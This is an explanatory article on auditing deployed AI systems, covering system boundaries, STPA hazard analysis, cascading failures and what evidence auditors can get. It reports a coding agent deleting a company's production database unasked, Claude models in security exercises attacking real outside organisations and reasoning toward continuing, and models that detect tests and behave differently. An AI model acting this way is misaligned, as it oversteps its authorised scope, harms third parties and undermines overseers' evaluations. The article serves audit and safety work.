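# Auditing deployed AI systems for misuse at scale and emergent harm

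## What an audit of a deployed AI system is, and what tests of a single model leave out

An audit of a deployed AI system checks an AI product that people already use against stated claims or standards, and produces evidence that others can rely on. It covers the trained network, the instructions, filters, tools, data and staff around it, and the way people use the product. Most AI testing has covered only the network. A developer trains it, scores its answers to questions, and decides whether to release it. A network that does well on those tests can still be part of a product that causes harm.

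In April 2026, an AI coding tool deleted the entire live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The tool was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the version of events from Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. By that version, the tool was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access key on the user's machine that opened everything in the account. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the tool used, deleted data immediately. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

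No pre-release test of Opus 4.6 could have covered that key or the lack of an undo. The model was partly at fault, since nobody had asked for a deletion. But the same mistake would have done far less damage to PocketOS if it had been made with a key with narrower permissions, or through the website.

### The terms

The *model* is the trained network that turns an input into an output, here Opus 4.6. The *AI system* is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, data, interface and operating staff, here Cursor as PocketOS had set it up, with the files and keys it could reach. Cursor was working as an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal. The *deployment pipeline* is the chain of components and companies through which a request and its answer pass, which here included PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway. What counts as one component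 depends partly on who is looking. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a content-moderation service, which is a single component to the developer who plugs it in but several to the company that runs it.

An *evaluation* is a test that measures what a model or system does. *Monitoring* means continuing to measure, or to collect records of use, while the product runs. An audit can use both, but it also needs a standard and someone in a position to judge against it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their idea of a proper audit from aerospace, where checks on how parts work together go back to the 1960s. Aerospace auditors are independent outsiders who follow a traceable process set by a standard. They test for a fault at the level where it occurs, so a fault of the whole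 aircraft requires a test of the whole aircraft. As an example of what happens otherwise, the paper opens with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had installed updated control software without adequate review, and the pilots had no training in countering its errors. Much of what is called AI auditing doesn't even have an independent auditor.

The standard an audit applies matters as much as the auditor's independence. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US criminal courts used to predict who would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score implied the same likelihood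 of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had statistics to support their claims, but they disagreed about what fairness required, and more data would not have settled that.

A *system-level risk* depends on how components, users, agents or companies combine, and testing one part alone does not reveal it. It is easily confused with *systemic risk*, a legal term that the European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act define differently. A system-level risk need not be large. The PocketOS deletion, for example, was a system-level failure that affected only one company and its customers.

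### Why a test of the model leaves a gap

The most obvious reason tests miss failures is the volume of use. Vadlamani and colleagues cite a figure of 18.9 million monthly users for Anthropic's Claude in early 2026. If each had one conversation a month, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur about 190 times a month, but a test of 10,000 conversations would probably miss it. Users also differ in ways a test set does not reproduce. Teachers planning lessons and programmers fixing code place very different demands on the same model, so a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one kind of use. The mix also changes after release, as people find uses that the test writers did not anticipate.

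Harm can also come from pieces that each look innocent. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, uses the example of phishing, in which a message tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the reader should click to see the details, as thousands of honest emails do. It is an attack because of the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model that wrote the message. Disinformation can work in a similar way, when a model accurately summarises true news stories and somebody adds misleading context afterwards. A test that scores answers one at a time would correctly pass all of these, because there is nothing wrong with the answers themselves.

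A fixed list of test questions also cannot reproduce the way agents, users and companies react to one another. Users change their behaviour in response to what a system tells them, and their changed behaviour becomes its new input. When several agents work together, one agent can build on another's mistake. In the opinion piece *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) gives the example of social media recommendation software, which is good at holding people's attention, as its makers intended, and has amplified polarisation and misinformation by doing so.

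Companies also react, often by leaving a job to one another. In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore firm FoloToy. According to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), the bear told PIRG's researchers how to find and light matches and talked with them at length about sex. It ran on a model from OpenAI, which then suspended FoloToy. OpenAI bars children under 13 from its own chatbot, but according to Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, it held the toymakers who buy access to its models responsible for keeping minors safe. When PIRG later tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about its plans, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. OpenAI answered that its rules apply to every developer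 and that it runs software to detect violations. Adult testers drew out the bear's answers, so the case shows a danger but not how many children were harmed. Still, a model made for adults was in a toy on sale, and a test of how the model treats adults would not have revealed that.

### How lopsided current practice is

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether an AI system lives up to ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They drew the measures from 257 academic papers and sorted them by the part of the system each one measures. The model is covered by 57.3% of the measures, its output by 42.6%, the interaction between users and outputs by 25.4%, and the data by 16.2%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts.) Davis and colleagues, citing the same work, give a share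 of only 3% for the full system. Fifteen of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use, which leaves only a handful for every other kind of harm.

Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so for most of them a researcher could get a number but have no stated way to tell whether it was bad. None of the papers discussed how to use its measures for long-term monitoring, though a few on environmental harm tracked energy use or emissions over time.

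Some research covers whole systems. Davis and colleagues searched for audits that deal with how AI components fit together and kept 58 of 4,259 documents. Nearly two thirds of the 58 propose or outline an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Healthcare is the most common field, at 34.5%, while general-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems, which underlie today's chatbots and agents, together make up 29.3%.

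Both reviews count publications, so they leave out what companies test in private. Rismani and colleagues searched for papers up to August 2023, and Davis and colleagues up to November 2024. The figures of 57% and 3% therefore describe academic research on AI ethics, mostly from before agents like Cursor came into wide use. They don't show how a large AI company divides its testing budget today.

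### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think more and better model tests would be the wrong response to all this. They argue that a model lacks information about how its answer will be used, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is safe without specifying a setting. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, and could reliably avoid helping a bioterrorist only by refusing to help with any bioengineering. Defences against misuse therefore belong mostly where the harm would occur. For example, email scanners and blocklists of malicious sites stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

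Narayanan and Kapoor would keep red teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its faults, but change its purpose. They think testers should find out how much an attacker can now do with a model, so that others have time to prepare, instead of asking whether it can be misused, since "the answer is always yes". They would also give the work to outsiders, because a developer has a reason not to look for the strongest attack. The developer may discover a danger it cannot fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

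The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse and says the claim applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured agreed. Yet many developers address that problem by training the model to refuse all nudity, which the essay calls a worthwhile tradeoff. This suggests that much of the dispute is about how much legitimate use a refusal would block. Refusing every nude image blocks some legitimate use, while refusing to write any email would remove a large part of the product.

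*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (O'Keefe, 2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule either way doesn't help. The argument of the essay it answers has also weakened in one respect since 2024, because it assumes a model that has only a single request to go on. An agent that researches a target, writes a message and sets up the page it links to has much more of the context, so it is reasonable to test whether the model stops at that point.

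Another reason to keep testing models by themselves is that the same model can be used in more products than auditors could ever audit. Davis and colleagues describe a few suppliers whose models go into millions of systems, and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) found that at least three of the toys it looked at seemed to rely partly on some version of ChatGPT. If a developer finds and fixes a fault before releasing a model, none of the products that use the model inherits the fault.

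A model's abilities also limit what anyone can build from it. The limit is inexact, since tools and careful instructions can get more out of a model than a plain test does. But giving a better interface to a model that cannot find flaws in software will not make it good at hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to provide early warning, which depends on measuring such abilities.

With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, there may be no single system to audit. Each person who downloads the model can run it with different filters or with none, and the developer can no longer monitor for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor count the ability to do so as a notable potential advantage of closed models. Only tests done before release can lead the developer to withhold the model. Neumann and Singh note that even an auditor who can inspect every parameter of an open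 model may be unable to see the software that a company has built around it.

Neumann and Singh want audits of the whole chain to complement model evaluations, and the evidence supports them, because the two answer different questions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sets out which questions each method can answer. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can show how often a system answers accurately, but only studying people at work can show whether AI assistants improve the quality of their work. Component tests also help locate the cause of problems that a system audit finds.

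The deletion at PocketOS had two causes: the agent tended to delete things that nobody asked it to delete, and Railway's programming interface had no way to undo the deletion. A test of the model could find the tendency, but only an examination of the whole system would have found the missing undo. Railway has since changed its interface so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours, which protects them from careless deletions by colleagues and by agents running on any model. The change doesn't remove the agent's tendency, so the same model could still make unrequested deletions at other hosting companies, some of which may have no such delay.

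## Deciding what belongs to the system and tracing how harm could arise

An auditor of PocketOS's coding tool could have found the missing undo only by treating Railway, the hosting company, as part of the system. An audit therefore starts by setting the *system boundary*, which separates what the auditor examines from what the auditor takes as given. The auditor then has to work out how harm could arise within that boundary in order to decide where to test.

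### Where the parts join

Many system failures happen where parts connect. Davis and colleagues, who found 58 system-level audits among 4,259 documents, distinguish three kinds of connection, each with a hospital example. *Inter-component integration* joins the parts of one AI system. For example, patient records may pass through a programming interface to a diagnostic model, and an auditor would check whether the transfer introduces formatting errors that affect the model's output. *System-environment integration* joins an AI system to the people and routines around it, such as physicians who use its recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first. In *multi-system integration*, one AI system feeds another, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and a separate program uses the summaries to predict risks and guide treatment.

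The methods for tracing harm depend on where it arises. Data moves through the parts of a single system in order, so developers can often trace a bad output back to the step that produced it. Physicians change how they work in response to a tool, so auditors have to observe or survey them, or run scenarios with them. Where two companies' systems connect, tracing harm depends heavily on what each company lets the other see.

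Davis and colleagues searched six databases for their review, looking for documents that mentioned auditing near a term for AI, because researchers have no agreed name for these audits. Two reviewers voted on each title and abstract, and a third helped settle disagreements. Most of the documents propose audit methods, which take more than 28 different forms. Together, the documents assess 33 qualities. The most common is technical performance, which 69% assess. Only 10.3% check compatibility (whether the connections between parts work together), and 6.9% check oversight (whether someone clearly has the authority to make decisions and uses it).

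Some of these audits examined only the model. Davis and colleagues point to work by DeGrave and colleagues (2025), who claimed to audit AI systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's performance, with figures such as sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects). A model can detect most melanomas in a test set and still serve patients badly if a clinic's photographs are blurred or its doctors ignore the warnings. Audits of connected systems had a similar gap, since auditors often assessed the supplier's model and the finished product separately and didn't test how the two worked together.

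### How small effects build up along a chain

An auditor who checks every join between components can still miss effects that accumulate over several of them. Neumann and Singh call this a *cascade*, and illustrate it with an imaginary mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. A bought-in prediction service classifies the result as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. An open-weight language model receives the plan and writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing remark about stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

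Every component here could pass its own test. The database retrieved relevant messages, and the language model wrote a suitable reply to the crisis described in its instructions. Components can also dampen or cancel one another's effects, so a fault in one may do no harm until somebody changes another. The route through the system also varies, since different components would have handled the message if the prediction service had found no crisis. An agent that chooses its tools while it works may assemble a new chain of components for each request, and no auditor can list every chain in advance.

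The employer in this example can see what it sends to the prediction service and what comes back, but not how the service reached its answer. The service's owner doesn't see the report that follows. The developer of the open-weight model may not know that the chatbot exists. Neumann and Singh argue that this is normal in AI supply chains, where each company generally sees and controls only the parts it manages. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models. This dependence limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

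Control has similar gaps. Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that Davis and colleagues also mention, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. This disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form.

An auditor can avoid the problem of the hidden chain by testing the finished product from outside. Such a test may show that employees' remarks turn into formal reports, but not which component to fix or who should fix it. Neumann and Singh propose audits of the whole chain to find this out, but these audits are still a direction for research, and they don't try one on a working product in the paper.

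### A hazard analysis in four steps

Nobody can follow every path forward, so safety engineers often start from the harm and work back. A widely used method is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the standard guide. STPA is based on a theory of accidents that MIT professor Nancy Leveson developed in the early 2000s. Older methods such as fault trees trace an accident back to a part that broke, while Leveson's theory also covers accidents in which every part worked as designed.

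STPA treats safety as a control problem. A *controller*, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, sends *control actions* to whatever it controls and receives *feedback*. It chooses its actions using a *process model*, its current picture of the thing it controls. Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during descent. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, so the computer's process model shows the craft on the ground, and the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. The lander crashes because the process model is wrong, although switching off the thrusters would have been correct after a real touchdown.

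*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case, a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, and the email reveals the appointment, even though all three tools worked. Doshi and colleagues apply an adapted version of STPA to this agent. The full method would go as follows.

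1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The analyst asks what each affected person values and turns the answer round. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Colleagues value prompt notice, so another is a late message. A *hazard* is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as private details sitting in an email that is about to go out.

2. **Draw who controls what.** The user instructs the agent, and the agent controls the calendar and the email account. On the diagram, control actions point down and feedback points up. The analyst can then check whether anyone approves an email before the agent sends it.

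3. **List the unsafe control actions.** Engineers at Google, who use STPA on the company's production software, give four types: a controller omits an action that is needed, takes a wrong or inadequate one, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The agent could fail to notify a colleague, for example, or could send an email with private details, or announce a change before making it.

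4. **Find the causes.** The controller may decide badly or receive wrong feedback. The action may never arrive, or the controlled process may respond incorrectly. In the calendar case, the appointment's title could have reached the agent with no label marking it as private.

The analyst then turns each finding into a requirement. Doshi and colleagues derived one that bars private information from notification emails unless the user has authorised it, and another that requires prompt notice of every change. They wrote both as rules for a separate program to enforce, so that safety would not depend on the agent following them. They then ran an automated search through all the short sequences of actions in a simplified mathematical model of the system. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. Because the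 model is simplified, the result depends on real tools labelling their data correctly.

The fourth step often uncovers feedback that nobody had thought much about. Google's engineers describe a 2021 outage that began with a program that trims the computing quotas of other services when they use less than their share. The program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota to match. The system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The engineers had taken great care over how the program adjusted quotas but had paid much less attention to the figures it received. The system was in a hazardous state for those weeks before any harm occurred, and a warning to the right person could still have prevented the outage.

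STPA takes skilled work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and says it is used mainly in fields such as aviation, where failures can kill people. Google reports finding hundreds of scenarios with engineer-weeks of work per analysis, which it considers little effort, but a small company that has built a product on someone else's model might not be able to spare even one engineer for that long. Google's trainers also report, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, that people in a two-day workshop struggled to learn how much detail to put in the control diagram.

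### What the method has found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and a generic text-to-image tool for artists. They spoke to developers of all three kinds of system, and for the image tools they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The losses they considered included death and injury, but also patient privacy and, for the artists, creativity.

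The analysis found that the sepsis program's role depends on hospital policy. The program is supposed to advise physicians, who make the final decision, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alerts, the program in effect controls them. An auditor who read only the technical description would get this relationship backwards on the diagram. The analysis also found missing feedback between teams, since model developers often use a dataset that another group collected and have no channel for telling that group about problems. Finally, it found that retraining or wider use can change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. Traditional STPA doesn't usually consider this cause of harm because it assumes that a system's abilities are fixed.

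In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they found that an order to shut down the agent is unsafe if it comes too late. The order may be late because the warning sits in a queue, or because staff make the right decision but must then go through an approval procedure. One of the monitoring delays they considered was 30 minutes, long enough for an agent to make many changes.

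The researchers combined STPA with two related methods. In the first, they read companies' published safety frameworks as if they were design documents and found four duties with no named owner. One was the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, although the frameworks did name someone who could expand one. In the second, they looked for how controls that were sound at first can weaken through ordinary use. For example, a company may install a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one, or a code reviewer who reads the agent's explanation first may tend to confirm it.

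These hazards are candidates, because Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data to confirm or rank them. The companies may also have assigned those duties without publicly naming who is responsible. Language models helped generate some of the scenarios, which may have skewed the list. AI-assisted analysis can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and finds that such a tool could omit a model call from its log or email a report with unresolved errors.

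STPA also works best when a system has a single controller. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, but they haven't yet fully covered systems with several agents or no single controller. Some of the chains Neumann and Singh describe have no single controller.

### A worked case: Anthropic's test incidents

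About a month after Carlucci and colleagues presented their analysis, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which the order to stop came too late. They happened during testing and involved no public product. OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and changed the diagnosis.

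All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a testing company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic's two accounts of the incidents contain most of the information needed for the steps of an STPA, although Anthropic did not publish one. The loss is harm to people and organisations outside the exercise. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack, running without its usual misuse filters, can reach machines outside the exercise. This hazard went unnoticed for about six months, from the earliest known incident in January 2026 until Anthropic discovered the problem in late July.

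Anthropic wrote the prompts and could stop the runs. Irregular built the environments and chose the fictional companies. The model sent commands to the machines. Transcripts and network logs provided feedback, but neither company monitored them closely enough to notice what was happening during the runs. The table lists the control actions that failed.

| Control action | What went wrong | Cause | Where the fault lay |
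|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the internet | Nobody did it | A misunderstanding between the two companies, and no thorough check of the connections beforehand | Set-up |
| Describing the surroundings to the model | The prompt wrongly ruled out internet access | Neither company knew about the open connection | Set-up |
| Limiting the targets | No prompt named the systems that were in scope | Anthropic left the search for the flag open-ended | Set-up |
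| Stopping the run from outside | It came too late | Nobody spotted the problem in the logs in time | Set-up |
| Abandoning the task | In one incident the model's command to quit had no effect | An error in the test software | Set-up |
| Sending commands to outside machines | The model should not have sent them | Biased reasoning and recklessness, in Anthropic's later view | Model |

The last row shows where Anthropic changed its mind. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because the models had received false information. By that reasoning, the models were like the lander that received a false touchdown signal. But in Thomas's example the lander had no evidence against the signal, whereas the models had plenty of evidence that they were on the real internet.

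Anthropic tested how much that evidence mattered. Researchers took individual results from the Claude Mythos 5 run, the most serious incident, and showed each one to a fresh copy of the model without the preceding history. The fresh copies were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, and the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue. It also acknowledged that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims in July about what they believed.

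In its written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In replays from one point in the run, it went on engaging the target in about 69% of samples. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firmer note in the instructions cut it to zero. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have prevented most of the harm from Opus 4.7. There is less reason to expect this of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model still took unauthorised actions in a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

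Ordinary tests of the model or the set-up would not have exposed the combination. In a properly sealed exercise, everything the model can reach is part of the exercise, so a model that attacks whatever it finds will do well, and it will be right if it writes that its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic looked for misbehaviour more directly in its alignment tests before release, but those tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and could not be solved within its limits.

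A check of the network would have found the open connection, and Anthropic believes that sealing it would have prevented all four incidents. But such a check would not show how a model would use a connection that somebody missed. Trial runs would probably not have shown this either. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target, so a model in a trial that went smoothly might never have used the connection. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to the incidents it reported in July.

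Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that combines the conditions, in which the set-up is faulty and the only solution lies outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the program running the exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. Every model that acted harmfully had also written that its situation was in some way fake, which this time was true. The exercise is good evidence that the combination is dangerous and that the newer models handle it better, but it doesn't establish how often any of them would behave this way in real use.

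### Boundaries that are too narrow or too wide

If an auditor had drawn the boundary around the model alone, they would naturally have recommended better training, and the connection would have stayed open for the next model. Drawing it around the test environment alone would have led them to seal the network but miss the model's recklessness. A boundary may be too narrow if the analysis relies on a fact about the outside, such as "there is no internet access", that nobody inside the boundary is responsible for checking.

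Another sign is that failures keep appearing outside the area examined. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and the search found no further case of similar severity. The wider search gave some reassurance about what the first had left out, but it required examining more than 3,000 times as many records.

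A boundary that is too wide produces hazards that nobody can control. For the text-to-image tools, Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary, because people could use the tool for almost anything and the analysts couldn't tell whether a given hazard was controllable. They narrowed it to making and publishing a particular product, such as a storyboard for a video. False or harmful images then became a hazard that people could control through the prompts they entered, the filters and the decision to publish.

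Carlucci and colleagues drew their system boundary at the AI company for a similar reason. They left harm to society as a whole to a higher-level analysis, because combining the two would have made theirs too diffuse to yield useful requirements. That boundary is reasonable for a coding agent that works inside one company, but for Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises it would have excluded Irregular and the environment with the open connection.

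A good starting point is to draw the system's boundary around what the company controls. Rismani and colleagues compare the analyst to a roofing company, which can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. But a company often depends on parts it doesn't control, as Anthropic did, and an auditor who left all of them out would repeat the mistake. Rismani and colleagues solved this by drawing three smaller boundaries for each system, around stages such as data collection, model development and use, and recording the control actions and feedback that pass between them. Each stage stays small enough to analyse, and the analyst can still follow a hazard from one to the next. For Anthropic's exercises, an auditor could draw one boundary around Irregular's environment and another around Anthropic's prompts and monitoring. The auditor would then record the promise of a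 sealed network as something that passes between the two, and a named person would have to verify it.

Two competent analysts may draw the system boundary differently and find different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge of their own work. An auditor should therefore record what they left out and why, so that another analyst can challenge the choice.

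## What evidence an auditor needs and how much confidence it supports

After defining the boundaries of a system, an auditor needs evidence of what happens inside it. A journalist with an ordinary account and an evaluator working at the company's offices can both call their work an audit, even though they see very different evidence. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, while *white-box* access also allows them to inspect the model's internals and how the company trained it. Vadlamani and colleagues describe an intermediate level for trusted outside auditors, *grey-box* access, which includes some documents and tests under controlled conditions.

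Those labels mostly describe access to the model, but much of the evidence about a deployed system concerns its settings, its users and the company's staff, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public product | What a user gets today, with the company's filters and instructions running | Why the system answered as it did, and how often real users ask such things |
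| Queries through the developer interface | How the model responds to thousands of controlled, repeatable requests | Whatever the finished product adds to the model |
| Usage records | What people use the product for, and how often | Anything that happens after the conversation ends |
| Internal transcripts | What agents did, step by step, in the company's own tests and work | How customers' agents behave |
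| Configuration and governance records | Which model, instructions and permissions were in force, and who could change them | Whether staff followed the written procedure |
| Interviews | How staff really make decisions, and which records exist | What staff don't know or won't disclose |

### Why the route to the model matters

In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which connects other software to the model. The nonprofit said its results on the web were comparable.

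Anthropic's objection would matter a great deal if it were right, because a public chatbot can add instructions, filters and a web search that a bare request through the developer interface doesn't get. The one-in-three figure could then describe a product that no voter uses. The results from the chatbot's website resolve most of this concern, provided the testers asked the same questions by both routes and asked enough of them. Results from the developer interface are still useful, since other companies build products on it and may add no election safeguards of their own. An auditor should report the two sets of results separately.

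A single instruction can change a system's behaviour a lot. RealityTest, built by the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether a system discloses that it is an AI. It covers 17 text models and 6 speech models. When people asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AIs in 8% to 92% of cases, but adding one instruction to suppress disclosure brought even the best models below 30%. The maker of a companion app could add such an instruction, and testing only the underlying model would not reveal it, so an auditor needs dated configuration records to rule it out.

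The wording of the questions explained 26–37% of the variance in RealityTest's results, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. Only 31% of people asked about identity directly when the situation was ambiguous, and people's questions varied far more than machine-written ones. An auditor could therefore send thousands of queries through the right interface and still get a misleading rate if the same person or program wrote all of them.

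Documents are also hard to use without someone to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor gets no more done with a million documents than with none. Chiodo wants access to people first. An engineer may be able to say in a minute which filter the team switched off last month and where to find the log.

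Staff statements are weaker evidence than the log itself, but they can still help. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers, though self-reported, raised METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Studying usage records without reading the conversations

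Usage records are the most direct evidence of what people do with a product, and also the most private. A company can't simply hand an auditor millions of conversations about people's health, work and relationships. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, described a partial solution in *Clio*. A language model reads the conversations so that no analyst has to:

1. The company draws a random sample of conversations. Claude writes a short summary of each one, such as what the user wanted done, under instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
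2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then sorts the summaries into clusters.
3. Claude reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description for it, again leaving out private details.
4. The software drops any cluster with too few users or conversations, since a small one might describe an identifiable person. Claude checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that still reveal too much.
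5. The software arranges the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse them by topic, size or language.

Tamkin and colleagues tried this on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

Later systems keep much of this design. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses Clio to match conversations to job tasks. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had language models label a large sample of messages, which no researcher read. Clio's privacy depends partly on a language model following its instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to the clustering and the counts so that including or excluding any one conversation barely affects the output. The noise also makes the output somewhat less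 detailed.

An outsider who sees only the finished clusters has to trust the company's sampling and labeling. The company decides which conversations go into the sample, and the first large Clio study covered only people using Claude's own app on free and Pro plans, which left out every product that other companies had built on the model. The outsider can't open a conversation to check whether "help with a security exercise" was a fair summary of it, and a model that labels conversations will miss some harmful ones and flag some harmless ones. An auditor could rely less on trust by planting artificial conversations before the company draws its sample, then looking for them in the results.

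The minimum cluster size protects privacy but also removes rare events. If ten users in a million are planning something dangerous, their conversations may never form a cluster big enough to keep. Clio and its successors are therefore much better at measuring common uses than at finding rare harm.

Companies face fewer privacy limits with transcripts of their own tests and can search them for specific events. When Anthropic searched its records after the cybersecurity incidents, the automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. This filter was sensible for that question but would have missed misbehaviour that involved no outside address, so the clean result covers only one kind of incident.

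### Models that suspect a test or recognise the user

Staged tests rely on a model treating the tester as it would a customer. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported on an early study by researchers from the MATS training program and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found leading models surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations. The problem has since grown. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracked the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

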